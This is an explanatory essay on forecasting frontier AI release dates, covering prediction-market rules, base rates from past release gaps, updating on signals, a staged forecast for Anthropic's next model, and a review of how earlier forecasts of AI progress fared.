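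Prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability, use detailed rules to avoid disputes over what counts as a release. Polymarket's *Grok 5 released by...?* counted an open test or an open waiting list, but not a closed test. *By when will OpenAI broadly release the model*, a question about GPT-5 on the play-money market Manifold, excluded anonymous trials on a public testing site and early previews on Microsoft's cloud. *Will GPT-5 be released before Oct 2025?* required the model to be available to any paying consumer in at least four of nine listed countries, and didn't count a smaller version released first.

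The forecaster also has to say which model the question is about, because "the next Claude" and "the next Fable" can have very different answers. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026, and followed it 21 days later with Opus 5.5, which performs at the level of Fable 5.1 on most work, according to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). Fable 5.2 came 69 days after Fable 5.1, on November 9 (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

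### When the wait is already long

The seven gaps between OpenAI's numbered versions from GPT-5 to GPT-6 were, in order of length, 28, 29, 49, 56, 56, 77 and 97 days. As time passes without a release, the forecaster can drop the gaps shorter than the current wait and recompute the odds from the rest.

| Days since the last release | Past gaps still possible | Chance of a release within 30 days | Median further wait |
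|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | all seven | 29% | 56 days |
| 30 | 49, 56, 56, 77, 97 | 60% | 26 days |
| 60 | 77, 97 | 50% | 27 days |
| 100 | none | no estimate | no estimate |

After 60 days, the two past gaps that are still possible imply a wait of another 17 or 37 days. Subtracting the elapsed time from the original average, a common mistake, would make the next version seem four days overdue. A long wait doesn't always mean a release is close. If past gaps had been 50, 60 and 400 days, a forecaster who had already waited 70 days should expect to wait 330 more.

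With so few gaps, the method understates the chance of a very long wait. The table implies that a release is certain by day 97, but the next gap could easily be longer than any before it. If n past gaps and the next one all come from the same process, the next one has a 1/(n + 1) chance of being the longest. Here that chance is one in eight at the start and about one in three after 60 days, when only two past gaps are that long. After 100 days the forecaster needs a wider reference class, such as gaps at other developers.

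### Announced dates and other signs

The easiest way to correct an announced date for past delays is to multiply the stated wait by how much longer earlier releases took than stated. On November 10, 2026, Musk said Grok 5 would come in January or February 2027, at most 110 days later. Earlier Grok models that he dated weeks or months ahead mostly took between one and a half and three times as long as stated. Multiplying 110 days by those ratios gives a release between late April and early October 2027. The correction shouldn't be applied to a date announced the day before a release.

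Other signs matter to the extent that they appear more often before a release than at other times:

new odds = old odds × (frequency before a release ÷ frequency at other times)

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of release within two months, or odds of 1 to 4. If reports that the base model is finished precede 90% of releases but appear in only 10% of other periods, one such report multiplies the odds by nine and raises the chance to 69%. If executives' posts that a model is coming "soon" precede 80% of releases but also appear in 60% of other periods, one such post raises the chance only to 25%. These frequencies are illustrative because nobody has counted the real ones.

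The table shows how long some recent signs came before the event they pointed to.

| Sign | Model | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| End of training | GPT-5.5 | public release after about a month |
| End of pretraining | Grok 4.5 | public release after five to six weeks |
| End of training | Grok 4.8 | still in testing after about 11 weeks |
| Private test | Grok 4.5 | public release after 10 days |
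| Leaked draft announcement | Mythos Preview | limited release after 12 days |
| Limited release | Mythos Preview | public release of the same class after 63 days |
| Promise of public release "within weeks" | Fable 5 | public release after 12 days |

The end of pretraining is probably the most useful of these, because the longest stage in the schedule is then over. Private tests are harder to interpret. Some start when a model is almost ready, and others start because the developer thinks it is too dangerous for general use.

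Outside evaluators tested Opus 5.5 before its release, so news that evaluators have a model is also a good sign that a release is coming. A lack of such news is little evidence against a release, since developers often ask evaluators to keep their testing confidential.

Official filings are useful for establishing what has already happened, such as a finished cluster or a signed contract, because a company can face legal action over false statements of fact. Predictions in filings and dates given on earnings calls are much less reliable. Rumours are almost useless. In April 2024, a speaker on a technology podcast repeated a rumour that GPT-5 would come out "any day, week or month", but it came out fifteen months later.

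### A forecast for Anthropic's next model

The following forecast uses what was known on December 5, 2026. It is for the first day any paying customer in the United States can use the model whose pretraining Anthropic moved from November to January. A release under any name counts, even with extra safeguards, but not if only selected organisations have access.

Anthropic may well release another Claude model before the one forecast here. The last two gaps between Fable versions were 84 and 69 days, so a successor to Fable 5.2 would be due between January 17 and February 1 if Anthropic ended its hold on general releases in time. That model would not count when scoring the forecast, because a training run that starts in January could not have produced it.

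Anthropic has not given a release date, so the forecast starts from the stages rather than from a corrected date. The probabilities are judgements based on the cases already described.

| Stage | Length and probability | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Delay beyond a start on January 15 | none 65%, 1 month 20%, 3 months 15% | Amodei said "at least" six weeks |
| Pretraining | 2 months 20%, 4 months 50%, 6 months 30% | most frontier runs take two to six months |
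| Post-training and testing | 1 month 30%, 2 months 50%, 4 months 20% | two recent models took up to six weeks, GPT-4 took seven months |
| Wait for general release | none 60%, 2 months 30%, 4 months 10% | misuse filters, government review, and the 63 days after Mythos Preview |

The post-training estimate is a little longer than recent cases suggest because two changes at Anthropic could slow the work. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is moving more than 100 technical employees away from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference. Anthropic has also set itself a higher alignment standard.

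The most likely lengths of the stages add up to six months, which would put the release in mid-July 2027. But if the stage lengths are independent, combining their probabilities gives only a 31% chance of a release by then.

A second estimate uses the gaps between OpenAI's major base models, which were 716, 420 and 133 days. Anthropic rarely says which of its models have a new base, so the best starting point is June 9, when Fable 5 made the Mythos class available to the public. That was 179 days ago, which rules out the shortest gap. The other two would put the release on August 3, 2027, or May 25, 2028. By the rule for small samples, the release is about equally likely to come before the first date, between the two, or after the second. This estimate spreads each one-third chance evenly over its period and starts in mid-April, the earliest date the stages allow.

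The combined forecast weights the stages at 80% and past gaps at 20%, because the gaps are few, come from another company and have been shrinking. The last column also includes a 10% chance that no such release ever happens, since Anthropic could abandon the run or keep the model for internal use and selected partners.

| Released by | Stages | Past gaps | Combined, if it comes out | Combined, with a 10% chance that it never does |
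|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 15, 2027 | 7% | 9% | 7% | 7% |
| July 15, 2027 | 31% | 28% | 30% | 27% |
| September 15, 2027 | 63% | 38% | 58% | 52% |
| November 15, 2027 | 85% | 45% | 77% | 69% |
| January 15, 2028 | 96% | 52% | 87% | 78% |
| March 15, 2028 | 99% | 59% | 91% | 82% |

If the model comes out at all, the forecast dates are

- **10%:** May 25, 2027
- **50%:** August 31, 2027
- **90%:** February 15, 2028

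The weights affect the 90% date much more than the median. Counting the stages and past gaps equally would move the median only to mid-September, but it would push the 90% date beyond May 2028. The whole forecast would be too late if AI assistance is shortening post-training faster than the recent cases show.

Some news during 2027 should change these dates much more than other news. If Anthropic confirms that pretraining started on time, the median in the stage schedule moves only about two weeks earlier, to mid-August. If it reports in mid-May that the base model is finished, the chance of a release by mid-July rises to 48%, and the chance of one by mid-September rises to 84%.

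If the model hasn't been released by mid-September, the median forecast release date moves to late November. The chance that it never comes out rises from 10% to 21%, because a dropped model and a late one look the same while people are waiting.

### How earlier forecasts did

Forecasters on Metaculus, which combines many people's predictions, and traders on Manifold and Polymarket have predicted release dates for several of these models. In the table, the bracketed range for each date forecast covers the middle 50% of the probability.

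| Question | When forecast | Forecast | Outcome | Error in the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When will OpenAI announce GPT-5? | end of 2023 | August 25, 2024 (May 18, 2024 to February 10, 2025) | August 7, 2025 | 347 days too early |
| The same | last forecast | August 14, 2025 (July 30 to September 12) | August 7, 2025 | 7 days too late |
| When can the public use GPT-5? | last forecast | August 12, 2025 (August 3 to September 3) | August 7, 2025 | 5 days too late |
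| Will GPT-5 launch by July 31, 2025? | mid-July 2025 | 19% | no | – |
| When will OpenAI release GPT-6? | October 2025 | March 9, 2027 (September 26, 2026, to December 15, 2027) | September 3, 2026 | 187 days too late |
| Will Grok 5 be out by June 30, 2026? | late April 2026 | 9% | no | – |
| The same | mid-May 2026 | 10% | no | – |

At the end of 2023, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will GPT5 be announced?* (2023) implied a wait of 238 days for GPT-5. The actual wait was 585 days, about two and a half times as long. The last forecasts before the release come from Metaculus' *When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?* (2023), which had 1,229 forecasters, and *When will GPT-5 be available to the general public?* (2024), which had 113.

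The two final forecasts were very accurate, but they came when GPT-5 was nearly out, which left much less to predict. Metaculus also publishes a baseline score, averaged over the time a question is open. A forecaster who treats every allowed date as equally likely scores zero. The 2023 forecasts scored –3.1, slightly worse than that uniform guess, and the longer-running question scored only 7.0 despite its accurate final forecast.

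The forecast for GPT-6 erred in the other direction, putting the release too late. exmateriae's *When will OpenAI release GPT-6?* (2025) had only 16 forecasters, whose range appears alongside Metaculus' *Will OpenAI announce a GPT-5 AI model in 2025?* (2025). Their median implied a gap of 579 days after GPT-5, but the real gap was 392. They may have been cautious because OpenAI had recently taken 877 days to get from GPT-4 to GPT-5. A stricter definition of release would not have helped them much. Riley (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI counters*, reports that two cheaper GPT-6 models were out by September 22, still before the start of the forecasters' middle range.

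Named models don't always arrive later than forecast. Part of the GPT-6 error came from branding, since OpenAI was still considering a name like GPT-5.7 a month before the launch. Two long-range forecasts are too few to show whether models usually arrive earlier or later than predicted, but both missed by at least six months and both outcomes fell outside the middle range. Forecasters probably need wider ranges for dates a year or more away.

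Traders did better on Grok 5. Prices in *Grok 5 released by June 30, 2026?* and on Polymarket three weeks later implied only about a one in ten chance of release. Musk had already missed two dates for the model, and traders seem to have doubted the next one.

### Scoring a probability

The Brier score measures how far a probability was from what happened:

score = (p − o)²

The Brier score of a forecast is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. In mid-July 2025, traders in *GPT-5 launches before July 31, 2025?* (2025) put the chance at 19%. OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 in time, so their score was 0.19², or 0.036. A forecast of 80% would have scored 0.64, and one of 50% would have scored 0.25.

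Under this rule, a trader gets the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If they think the model has a 19% chance of coming out and forecast 19%, their expected score is 0.19 × 0.81² + 0.81 × 0.19², or 0.15. Forecasting 0% instead would give a worse expected score of 0.19, because they would score 1 in the 19% of cases where the model came out. A single result is weak evidence of skill, since a forecaster can get a good score through luck.

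To score a range of dates, the forecaster can treat each date as a separate yes-or-no question, whether the model is out by then, and average the scores. Suppose Anthropic's model comes out on October 1, 2027. The forecast's probabilities for the first five dates in the table, which account for the chance of no release, were 7%, 27%, 52%, 69% and 78%. The outcomes would be no, no, no, yes and yes, for an average score of 0.10, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50% on every date.

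### Most forecasters expected too little progress

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions about AI capability and revenue with what happened. Superforecasters (people with the best records on geopolitical questions) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted would happen in six months generally took six to 18 months.

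| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
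| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| When AI solves a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | about 2054 (median of over 1,000 researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd was more bullish than most and still missed badly on the first two. He says he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, because in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. He also says he treated benchmark scores as if they rose in a straight line. Scores on a new benchmark tend to multiply, so a rise from 2% to 4% should suggest a later rise from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%.

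Some forecasts were about right or too fast. Most people correctly expected AI to have little effect on total economic output and employment by now. Todd's own median forecast for frontier AI revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which now looks too high.

The scenario *AI 2027* is the best-known forecast that expected too much progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, graded it in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July 2026 they raised that estimate to about 75%. At those rates, progress that was predicted to take a year took 16 to 18 months. Todd puts the pace at 70–90% and considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts. However, *AI 2027* underestimated how much AI companies would earn. It had the largest one earning $38 billion a year in September 2026,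 when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

Todd's conclusion is well supported for this period, but the misses are not independent. If AI capabilities in general improve faster than expected, forecasts of mathematics, programming and revenue will all be too low, so several of the misses in the table may reflect one large mistake. Progress also accelerated during this period, so forecasters who now add a large correction could overshoot if it slows.

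### A late name and an early capability

At the end of 2023, Metaculus forecasters expected GPT-5 to come out nearly a year earlier than it did. But capability rose faster than the trend for models without reasoning, which was 6 points a year on the ECI. Starting from GPT-4's score, that trend would have reached 140.6 by August 2025, when GPT-5 came out. OpenAI's o1 had already passed that level in December 2024, eight months earlier. Researchers fitted the trend later, so it isn't a forecast anyone made at the time, but it shows how far a reasonable extrapolation would have underestimated progress.

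The project meant to become GPT-5 ran late, while OpenAI's work on reasoning succeeded under a different name.

GPT-5 came about eleven months later than the forecast, and the capability came about eight months earlier than the trend. Averaging the two would hide both errors, leaving one of less than two months, which looks like skill. The errors also call for opposite corrections. A forecaster who learned from Todd's review to expect faster progress, and moved every release date earlier, would have done even worse on GPT-5.

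A model can be released early without being much more capable. GPT-6 came out six months before the forecasters' median date, but it barely beat GPT-5.6 Sol on the Artificial Analysis index. A delay can also push back a release more than it pushes back capabilities. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's delay could make its next model six weeks late while hardly postponing dangerous capabilities.

A customer who has been promised Grok 5 needs to know when that model will be released, while a developer estimating how long its current model can bring in revenue needs to know when any rival will release a better one, whatever its name.

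The forecast for Anthropic's next model therefore needs a second question, about whether any company's model will reach an ECI score of 180 by the median release date of August 31, 2027. The best score was 162.5 in June 2026, and at the trend of 14 points a year it would reach about 180 by that date. A forecaster who trusted the trend would put the chance at 50%. METR's evidence of faster progress at Anthropic and the record in Todd's review both suggest a somewhat higher chance, perhaps 60–65%. The second forecast could come true even if Anthropic releases its next model after August, because a rival's model or another Anthropic model could reach 180.
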